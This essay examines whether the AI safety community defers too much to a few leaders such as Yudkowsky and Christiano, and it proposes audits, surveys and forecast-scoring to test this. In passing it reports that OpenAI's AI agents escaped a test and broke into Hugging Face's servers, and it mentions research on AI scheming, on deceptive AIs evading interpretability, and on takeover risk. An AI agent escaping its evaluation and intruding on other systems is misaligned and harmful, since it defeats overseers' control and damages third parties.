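Some reforms may strengthen the scientists who already dominate. Several major AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more papers. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted about ten times as many papers as the rest. The five did much of the reviewing and favored papers close to their own interests, so the accepted papers clustered around fewer topics. The researchers chose the model's settings by hand and present it as an illustration, not a forecast. Conferences that use the rule could check whether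 the range of accepted topics has narrowed.

Another possibility is to help established scientists move into new fields. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) studied how often 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years wrote highly disruptive papers, which later researchers cite without citing the earlier work behind them. Everyone wrote fewer such papers relative to their output as they aged. But scientists who kept entering new fields still wrote them about as often late in their careers as specialists did early on. Those who kept moving also published fewer papers overall, so a funder who rewards output would discourage them. People who can succeed in several fields may be unusually inventive to begin with, so it is uncertain how much others would gain from moving.

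Forcing eminent scientists to retire has the least support. The studies of evolution and plate tectonics found no special resistance among older scientists, and the deaths of older stars had little effect on their fields. Fields would also lose a great deal. In Kelty and colleagues' data, stars introduced about ten times as many new combinations of terms as other physicists, although scores on this measure also rose with the number of papers a person had published. The 20.7% fall in papers by a star's former co-authors suggests that many people depended on the star's ideas, funding or advice.

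Young researchers may lose the most if limits on dominant scientists also keep the two from working together. According to *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (2019), junior researchers who published with a top-cited scientist had a better-than-average chance of becoming top-cited themselves by the twentieth year of their careers, whether or not they worked at a prestigious institution. This is probably partly because eminent scientists can choose promising partners. But experienced scientists also seem to help younger ones try new ideas. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, the papers most likely to use newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. A funder can encourage such partnerships and still reserve money for people who want to challenge the senior partner's theory.

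## Finding out how far AI safety researchers defer to a few leaders

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, training programs and forums concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Its members often complain that it follows a few leaders. The first question to answer is whether they are right, which is separate from whether following those leaders makes the community less accurate. An audit could answer the first question in five steps.

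1. Who is heard: list the people and works that researchers credit with shaping their views.
2. Who pays: work out each funder's share of the field's salaries and grants.
3. Who trains newcomers: compare trainees' views with their mentors' when they apply, when they finish and a year later.
4. Where work is judged: find out who decides which research gets published or noticed.
5. How people came to their views: ask them privately, and trace each answer to its source.

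The first four steps measure how much opportunity leaders have to shape other researchers' opinions. Only the fifth step can show that anyone defers to them, because researchers who read the same essays and rely on the same grants may still check the arguments for themselves.

### Who is heard

Research on alignment, which tries to make AI act in line with human values, grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's work. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article from the AI news site Transformer, Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years earlier. Many of today's most prominent researchers say that his essays or his very long Harry Potter fan fiction helped persuade them to join the field. A few academics also had early influence, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

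TsviBT admits to having worked on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky did. This is better evidence of deference than joining a field because of someone's writing, which people can do without deferring to the writer. In *The problem of graceful deference*, from November 2025, TsviBT argues that the people around Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. TsviBT blames this on many people deferring at once.

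Wei Dai replied that several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious at the time. For example, Yudkowsky had thought a small team could win the race to build advanced AI while also making it safe, and had not worried enough that trying would inspire others to race. Wei Dai asked why so few people noticed these mistakes, and whether the reason was their youth, Yudkowsky's confident style, or salaries from an organization Yudkowsky had founded. TsviBT took being paid as a reason not to defer, and remembers telling dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer.

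These are two people's recollections of one circle about ten years ago. They are good evidence that deference happened, since people rarely invent this kind of admission. But they also show open dissent in the circle, because Wei Dai published objections at the time. An audit should therefore record whether people read a leader's critics, as well as how often they cite the leader.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), a funder with close ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. That figure comes from Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most independent organizations depend on donors like Coefficient.

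The $205 million alone isn't enough to calculate Coefficient's share of total spending. If everyone else spent the same amount over the same period, its share would be half, but if they spent $820 million, it would be a fifth. The share also depends heavily on whether the total includes the safety teams that AI companies pay for themselves. An audit should calculate it both ways, because a researcher at OpenAI doesn't need a grant from Coefficient but does have a reason to please their employer.

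Organizations that look separate may also have common origins. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. METR has hired people from Coefficient and two other organizations linked to effective altruism.

Money may influence what people study. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Researchers might equally have taken it up because it looked promising. To find out, an auditor could check whether they started before or after the grants became available. The funding evidently doesn't determine what everyone studies, since Google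 DeepMind was cutting back some of its own work on the subject when Transformer's article came out.

### Who trains newcomers

Applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer reports that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, and that a small group of donors linked to effective altruism funds both MATS and ARENA, another training program. A few mentors and selectors can therefore have considerable influence over who enters the field.

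Trainees may agree with their mentors because the program chose people who already agreed, or because the trainees changed their minds afterwards. Suppose 30% of all applicants share the mentors' view on some question when they apply. Among those admitted, 60% shared it when they applied, and 70% share it a year after they finish. Selection then accounts for 30 points of the 40-point increase, and changes of mind during or after training account for the other 10. A program could make this comparison by asking a few questions on its application form and asking them again a year after training ends.

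Even the 10 points wouldn't all be deference, because some trainees will have learned good reasons for the mentors' view. The later questionnaire should therefore ask for the best objection to that view. A trainee who can't name one has probably taken the view on trust.

### Where work is judged

Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or on the more selective Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, people must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. Existing members therefore decide who joins, although academic departments hire in much the same way.

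People have practical reasons for avoiding conferences and journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. But when David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, they often said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

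The field is also concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many researchers' colleagues are their friends or partners. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone familiar than to vet a stranger. All this makes it harder for an outsider to count how many separate groups have examined a claim, though it isn't unusual for a small field and doesn't prove that people share opinions.

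Some claims may come from fewer groups than the number of papers suggests. A 2025 paper quoted in Transformer warned that most papers reporting "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, came from a small set of overlapping authors in one close-knit community. An auditor could check this with the measures of shared authors and methods that Danchev and colleagues used for drug research.

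### The dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers may also keep quiet because they fear their employer. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

The most serious recent accusation concerns three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whose dismissal by OpenAI became public on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

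OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust," and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but did not disclose what the three researchers had done.

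The researchers give a different account. According to Korbak, OpenAI said the reason was how Korbak communicated with METR, but talking to METR was Korbak's job. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that they followed the rules in place at the time. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. Wang says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

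Nobody denies that Wang opened the message or that Korbak and Balesni were in close contact with outsiders. The two sides disagree about whether this broke the rules and whether it was the real reason. It would help to know whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from people who raised fewer concerns.

Dismissals can discourage dissent whatever the reason for them. If employees believe that three colleagues lost their jobs for speaking up, they may keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. So far the evidence for this effect is mainly the three researchers' own fear of it, and an anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff would be much better evidence. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 employees had been willing to sign a petition on another safety question, Pacing the Frontier. An audit should record pressure from an employer separately from deference, because someone who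 stays silent out of fear may disagree completely.

### What researchers say about one another

The research organization FAR.AI published *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four of them said that many people in the field don't think enough for themselves and are too ready to adopt the views of a small elite, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Eight thought the field was too insular. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realizing it.

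But when the interviewer asked about AI itself, the answers varied.

| Question | More common answer | Less common answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will the first human-level AI resemble today's language models? | Roughly yes: 7 | Roughly no: 4 |
| Is the usual story of a takeover by misaligned AI right? | At least partly: 7 | No: 2 |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | Likely: 4 | Unlikely: 1 |
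| Is it good to campaign for a pause in AI development? | No: 3 | Yes: 1 |

The numbers don't add up to 17 because not everyone discussed every question. Nine interviewees also thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, so criticizing the founders was hardly taboo.

The interviews probably make the field look more independent than it is. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and asked them not to defer to others in their answers. Nobody from MIRI was available, which left out the people most likely to defend Yudkowsky. The complaints about insularity aren't fully independent of one another, because Krueger and Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, were both interviewed and are also two of Transformer's main sources.

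A survey can compare what people believe with what they think everyone else believes. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports this comparison for about 125 alignment researchers. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues generally did. The researchers also wrongly predicted that the community would see advancing AI and making it safe as incompatible goals.

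Anyone who had adopted what they thought was the community's view would have expected AGI within five years. Most respondents were therefore not deferring to the perceived majority on that question, although they may have been following a particular person who expected AGI later. They were much better at guessing which research directions their colleagues favored than when their colleagues expected AGI. This makes sense, because researchers can see what others work on but may hear forecasts only from the people who talk about them most.

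Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their respondents through LessWrong, so they will have missed researchers who avoid it. The forecasts are also out of date, but the survey would be easy to repeat.

A smaller survey from 2026, CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, found wide disagreement among 14 researchers, who privately rated their agreement with a series of statements on an 11-point scale. They disagreed most about whether more effort should now go to preventing AI from causing vast suffering than to preventing extinction and similar catastrophes. The standard deviation of their answers was 3.2 points, the same as if the answers had been spread evenly over the whole scale.

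The researchers also differed from users of the Effective Altruism Forum, who answered the same questions. The researchers split almost evenly on whether deceptive AIs will evade mechanistic interpretability tools, while 84% of the forum users agreed that they will, so the forum users were clearly not copying this panel. But a commenter estimated that about five of the 14 researchers worked mainly on animal welfare or the welfare of digital minds, so the panel's disagreements may not be typical of alignment researchers.

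Future surveys should ask people how they came to a view as well as why they hold it, because the reasons people give can be true but leave out the main cause, as TsviBT's did. They could ask people to divide 100 points between their own work and the people who influenced them. If Dana gives Eli 50 points and Eli gives Christiano 80, then 40% of Dana's view traces back to Christiano, even if Dana has never read Christiano's writing.

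The timing of a survey matters too. If an organizer invites people who already fit in, sends them essays by the field's best-known members and then polls them, the poll will partly measure how persuasive the essays were.

### Open disagreement and new entrants

Leaders in the field disagree with one another in public, as Hendrycks's criticism of Anthropic's leaders shows, and they don't always persuade their followers. In November 2026, Christiano said that AI companies should immediately stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security against theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports him admitting that few people share this view, which suggests that researchers don't defer to him on everything.

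The field is also growing in places its early leaders don't control. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety has become a "super hot topic" among students in academic computer science, where most people used to dismiss it.

Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, but new institutions don't always bring new sources of opinion. Christiano used to be head of AI safety at the American institute and Wang led a team at the British one, and both had previously been at OpenAI. An audit should count people who learned about AI risk somewhere else, not just people with a new employer.

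### What a hundred repetitions would add

Christiano is a good subject for tracing an opinion to its source. He helped invent the technique of training language models on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On November 9, 2026, he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Suppose a hundred people now say the same thing.

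Much of the apparent support would come from news coverage, including five pieces that all report one person's opinion. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) described the lectures in an article on November 12, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) described them on November 14. Patel published an interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), on November 16, and Constantin summarized it the next day. EconoTimes published *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) on November 18.

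The claim can also change as people repeat it. Christiano put the risk at about 10% over the next year, and near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. Anyone who repeats the 50% without the condition makes a stronger claim. Christiano also said he was speaking as a private citizen, but a reader who remembers only Constantin's headline might think the 10% was OpenAI's estimate.

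The next step is to look at the evidence behind the claim. Christiano told Patel that he had changed his mind because of a finding by METR and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Others can examine the mathematical results for themselves. They can also use METR's work as evidence, though METR began inside Christiano's own organization.

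To see what the hundred people add, suppose a listener starts at even odds that the risk is high, by some agreed definition, and thinks Christiano three times as likely to say so if it is. Suppose also that a careful reader of the public evidence would agree with Christiano 80% of the time if the risk is high and 40% of the time if it isn't. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

| Who agrees with Christiano | Odds that the risk is high | Probability |
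| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody else | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 100 people who would repeat the claim either way | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One person who reads the public evidence carefully | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 100 people who read that evidence in the same way | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The same 100, and one person with separate evidence worth 2 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

The people who only repeat the claim add no evidence, like the followers of Goldman's guru. In practice, careful readers would sometimes notice different things, so the second and later ones would add a little. A listener who mistakenly treated each repetition as separate evidence of just 1.1 to 1 would raise the odds from 3 to 1 to more than 40,000 to 1.

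The listener also needs to know how many people read the evidence and were not persuaded. If a thousand people read it carefully and only a hundred agreed with Christiano, that low rate of agreement would be a reason to doubt the claim. Unpersuaded readers seldom say so, so an auditor would have to ask them.

Some agreement does come from elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed on June 29, 2026 that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. Christiano gave his lecture more than four months later, so Irving can't have been repeating it. But Irving was talking about when superintelligence will arrive, not how likely a takeover is. He and Christiano had also both worked on safety at OpenAI, so they may share some assumptions.

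The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar warning at the Toronto event, according to Field. Hinton organizes the lectures, and organizers often choose speakers they agree with, so it is not very surprising that the two gave similar warnings there. Hinton's opinion adds more evidence if he formed it through his own work on neural networks than if he got it from reading Christiano.

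The lectures could also provide a direct test of deference. Anyone who surveyed AI safety researchers before November 9 could ask them the same questions again, then compare how much the answers changed among those who had heard Christiano's claim and those who hadn't. Comparing the two groups matters because the mathematical results may have changed people's minds too. If those who heard the claim moved much further, the surveyor should ask them which of Christiano's arguments convinced them, since those who can't name one were probably deferring.

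## Judging whether that deference costs accuracy

If AI safety researchers defer to a few leaders, the community could lose accuracy in two ways. Its forecasts could repeat the leaders' errors, and too many of its researchers could do the work the leaders favor. The forecasts are easier to check, because some have already turned out right or wrong.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to any other smart person who has thought about it for a long time. Yudkowsky had recently begun saying in public that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel feared that newcomers were taking this estimate from Yudkowsky, or from people who had taken it from him.

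Garfinkel gives six examples of Yudkowsky's overconfidence, two of which are failed predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001, he expected his small team to build AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel gives three more examples of arguments he thinks Yudkowsky trusted too much. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to write a program that would improve itself and abruptly transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since been central to AI progress. Garfinkel also thinks the case for AI risk in the early 2010s had too many gaps to support Yudkowsky's estimate of about 50%, and that Yudkowsky later relied too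 heavily on a theorem about rational choice. The last example is that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have publicly acknowledged this record.

Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and expected a complete list to make Yudkowsky look better. The examples show that Yudkowsky can be confident and wrong, but not how often this happens. To decide whom to trust, a newcomer would need to see all of Yudkowsky's predictions and those of the people they might trust instead.

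One alignment researcher replied that anyone who explores new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often made no big claims. On this view, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and the community's shift towards Yudkowsky's views counts strongly in his favor. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve extra weight. The community already takes AI risk seriously, and now needs to know whether the chance of disaster is closer to 5% or 99%. The shift is also weak evidence if people changed their views out of deference.

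Garfinkel later conceded that in the post he hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long experience, or explained how he chose the examples. He might also have dropped the example about rational choice. But he still thought that Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic, overconfident predictions and that many people deferred to him. His evidence was that readers reacted strongly to a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote of dying with dignity, although it contained no important new arguments. Some of those readers may simply have been upset that one of the field's founders had lost hope.

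### Agreement without deference

People can also agree about AI risk because those who disagree have left. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued in 2023 that a small community had spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. People who find the danger absurd usually work on something else. Newcomers therefore hear polished arguments for the danger but only casual objections to them.

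Suppose that 1,000 people look into the subject and form independent impressions of the chance of catastrophe, and that the more worried ones are more likely to stay.

| Chance of catastrophe | People | Share who join the field | People who join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| 5% | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| 1% | 400 | 5% | 20 |

The average estimate is 7.9% among all 1,000 people but 15.1% among the 260 who join. Nobody has deferred to anyone, so a surveyor couldn't remove the bias by asking members for their independent impressions and would have to find the people who left.

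Sempere also suspected social pressure, because people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI. People separated from their usual surroundings become more open to unusual beliefs, true or false. Much of this argument draws on Sempere's experience of one circle between 2016 and 2019, and Sempere acknowledged that perhaps nobody still held the criticized views.

One respondent replied that the field is now old enough for both sides to have found most of the good arguments. A tenfold difference in effort matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. The respondent also thought that social pressure outside the community was stronger and pushed the other way, since AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction. Both points are reasonable, but the first doesn't help someone who judges the risk by counting experts, because the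 experts are still the people who stayed.

Outsiders' disbelief is also evidence. *Ingroup Deference* gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about AI risk despite knowing what he thinks. The more of an expert we consider Yudkowsky, the more it should count that his opinion failed to persuade Zuckerberg. (Someone who runs an AI company has other reasons to play down the danger, though.)

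A commenter on Sempere's argument accepted much of the experts' reasoning but lowered the estimate to about 5% to allow for these biases. If many people do this, experts who want the public to believe 20% have a reason to say 40%.

### Forecasts that have resolved

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached the standard in July 2025.

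If we take Christiano's forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had trusted them equally could therefore give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If AI had failed, the same reasoning would have given Christiano only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84). Christiano worked this out in advance but said it would also be reasonable to change the weights very little, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

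Luck also contributed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved by then.

Both leaders had thought gold unlikely, so someone who deferred to either would have been surprised. One commenter on their disagreement gave it a 30% chance, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%. On this question, people in the wider field may have known something the two leaders didn't.

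A larger comparison comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity made predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
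| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. The institute doesn't separate AI safety researchers from other experts, so this result doesn't measure the accuracy of the AI safety community. But it is some evidence against the idea that people close to the subject exaggerate AI progress while detached forecasters judge it accurately.

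The tournament also gives an idea of what a community could lose by deferring. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, an advantage people would have lost if they had all copied one forecaster. But even the median didn't beat extending existing trends, and no way of averaging the two groups' forecasts would have removed their shared underestimate of AI.

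A later survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, comes closer to testing the community itself. It reports on 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI that was better than people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

The forecasters' median prediction for a test of extremely hard mathematics was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about a programming test (they predicted 88% and the result was 81%) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (they predicted 62% and the result was 82%). They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

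These errors don't all go in the direction we might expect worried people to favor, and people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. But nobody knows how the group would have done if its members had read less of one another's work. The individual answers could show how strongly the members' errors were correlated, although eleven questions are far too few for a precise figure.

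Some of the community's best-known forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described how AI might reach superintelligence within about three years. Its writers scored their own predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they described. Averaging over individual predictions, many of them about computing power, gives 75%. Most of their descriptions of what AI would be like were on schedule. By the end of 2025, the writers expected AI to take off later than they had at the start of the year, but their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

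Superforecasters have come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from summer 2025 with forecasts from the following spring. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, the superforecasters' rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

In the spring survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. These forecasts count against the idea that only people who defer to AI safety leaders expect fast progress, although superforecasters may read those leaders too.

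### Why these scores say little about catastrophe

Someone can be right about AI progress and still be wrong about the danger. Suppose two people make the same forecasts about how capable AI will become, including a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2040. One thinks such AI would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 80%. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are 4.5% and 72%, but they will get the same score on every question about AI capabilities.

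In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Forecasters' short-term accuracy therefore gave no reason to favor either high or low estimates of the risk.

Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose one person gives an AI takeover a 50% chance over three years and another gives it 3%. If three years pass without one, the odds shift by 0.97/0.5, or about 2 to 1, in favor of the less worried person, which is no more than the Olympiad result shifted them toward Yudkowsky. If the 50% applied only if companies took no precautions, as Christiano's did, and the companies took some, we would learn even less from those three years. And if a takeover did happen, there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

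People could forecast intermediate steps, such as whether AI agents will hide their mistakes from the people supervising them. But the people who disagree have to agree on which steps matter. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, and found no clear disagreement that would be settled before what Christiano called "the end of days."

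### Politics, interpretability and the case for concentrating

TsviBT's complaint about the neglect of politics and Hendrycks's about the rush into interpretability are harder to test. Transformer also reports complaints from computational linguists that interpretability trainees reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic conferences and journals.

A field that expects to have little time has good reason to concentrate its researchers on one approach. In the earlier example of ten researchers choosing between approaches A and B, each person on the sound approach had a 50% chance of solving the problem. Suppose that figure is for ten years of work at a steady rate, and that A again has a 70% chance of being sound.

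| Time available | Each person's chance on the sound approach | Best split | Success with best split | Success with everyone on A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten years | 50% | 6 and 4 | 97% | 70% |
| Two years | 13% | 8 and 2 | 54% | 52% |
| One year | 7% | 10 and 0 | 35% | 35% |

A group that puts everyone on the favorite loses 27 percentage points if it has ten years, but less than two points if it has two years. People who already know one another can also work together faster, which matters more when time is short.

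The harm from concentration therefore depends on how much time the field has, and people may have taken their forecast of that from their leaders. Experts in the spring 2026 survey expected AGI, by a demanding definition, around 2050, far later than many AI safety researchers do. If the community's short timelines are wrong, they could also lead it to neglect approaches it had time to try. Neglect is most dangerous where single results are nearly uninformative, as in Zollman's model, because an early disappointment can then end work on a good approach.

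Political work could also give researchers more time. Suppose the ten researchers have two years, and two of them try to persuade governments to slow AI down enough to give the others ten years. The other eight would succeed 94% of the time if the campaign worked and 47% of the time if it didn't. If all ten did research instead, they would succeed 54% of the time, so the campaign is worthwhile if it has at least a 15% chance of working.

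TsviBT's complaint is therefore mostly about whether politics could have worked, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe," so governments might not have listened in the 2010s. But an earlier campaign might have made alignment less fringe. Deference may explain why few people considered politics, but that doesn't show that the choice not to pursue it was wrong.

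The evidence on interpretability is also mixed. Google DeepMind's retreat from some of its interpretability work suggests that a popular approach can lose support when an organization reconsiders it. But the retreat doesn't show that the earlier investment was a mistake, since DeepMind may have needed to do that work to learn what the approach could do. If researchers elsewhere now leave interpretability because DeepMind did, they will still be deferring to others, just not the same ones as before. Particular results that changed their minds would be a more reassuring reason to leave.

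A stronger sign of correction is that the field has abandoned some of Yudkowsky's early plans. Around 2001, his institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, for building AI. According to Garfinkel, the technical work from that period has had little clear use, and many researchers have since moved away from Yudkowsky's expectation of a very sudden AI takeoff. So the community does eventually drop some of its founder's ideas, though it may have taken too long to do so.

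### Applying the copying threshold

The earlier model of voters who copy a leader gives a rough idea of how much deference can reduce accuracy. In a large group, the majority can no longer overrule a mistaken leader once the rate of copying exceeds 9% if members judging alone are right 55% of the time, 17% if they are right 60% of the time, and 29% if they are right 70% of the time.

The AI safety community has several leaders who disagree in public, so assuming a single leader gives the worst case. The table shows how often the majority of a very large community would be right if each leader were right 70% of the time. In the last column, the copiers divide equally among three leaders whose errors are independent.

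| Members right on their own | Chance of copying | One leader | Three independent leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 10% | 70% | 97% |
| 55% | 30% | 70% | 78% |
| 60% | 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 30% | 70% | 97% |
| 60% | 50% | 70% | 78% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 97% |

In the row for 60% and 30%, for example, 42% of all members reach the right answer without copying. Each correct leader adds another 10%, so one correct leader out of three is enough for a majority.

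All these inputs are guesses. No one has measured how often AI safety researchers copy their leaders, so the range of 10% to 50% is wide enough to include both a fairly independent community and a very deferential one. Most alignment researchers in the survey rejected what they took to be the common view of AGI's arrival, which suggests little copying on that question. TsviBT's memories suggest more copying in Yudkowsky's circle. The leaders' accuracy is unknown, and their errors are probably not independent, since they have read one another's work for years.

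The table also overstates how much accuracy is lost through deference, because it assumes that members who stopped copying would make independent errors. They would still have read the same essays and trained with the same mentors. Suppose this shared background makes the majority of even a very large community only as accurate as a majority of five independent voters. If members are right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 68% of the time, so deferring to a leader who is right 70% of the time would not reduce accuracy. If members are right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 84% of the time, and deferring to that leader would reduce accuracy by 14 percentage points.

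On some questions, members may be wrong more often than right. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave all four AI achievements less than even odds, so most would presumably have answered no to a yes-or-no question about each. On such questions there is no safe level of copying to calculate, because a large independent majority would be wrong too. The community would do better to follow a well-informed leader, if it could identify one.

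### What would show a loss

The most direct test is to collect private forecasts before and after a leader speaks on a subject, then score both sets once the answers are known. If the average of the first set is repeatedly more accurate, deference is making the community less accurate. If the average of the second set is better, people are gaining more by learning from the leader than they lose by making more similar forecasts. A survey of a hundred short-term questions would give a useful answer much sooner than one with eleven.

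The community could also check how its members first answered the questions that leaders got wrong. If most members were wrong too, deferring less wouldn't have helped, and the community needs people with different information.

A research funder could follow up on good proposals that it rejected for being out of fashion. If those applicants found money elsewhere and the community later adopted their results as often as its grantees' results, the funder was probably backing too narrow a range of work. To test the complaint about interpretability, specialists could read a random sample of papers without knowing who wrote them and count how many repeat known methods. They would need to do the same for another field, because every field has some repetition.

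### Cheap changes that would help anyway

Some changes are worth making even if deference turns out to be harmless.

1. Organizers can ask people for a probability before a talk or a reading group, which takes a minute.
2. Leaders who disagree can publish probabilities for events in the next year or two, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did. One such question proves little, but fifty would begin to show whose judgment to trust on which subjects.
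3. A funder can pay a few capable skeptics to spend a year making the best case that the risk is low. This would cost a few salaries and would partly correct the imbalance that Sempere described. The funder should choose people who already doubt the risk, because someone who is only playing the part may not look as hard.
4. Training programs can ask people who leave the field why they left, and publish the answers without names.
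5. Interpretability researchers can ask a specialist from outside the community to check whether a method is new before they spend months on it.
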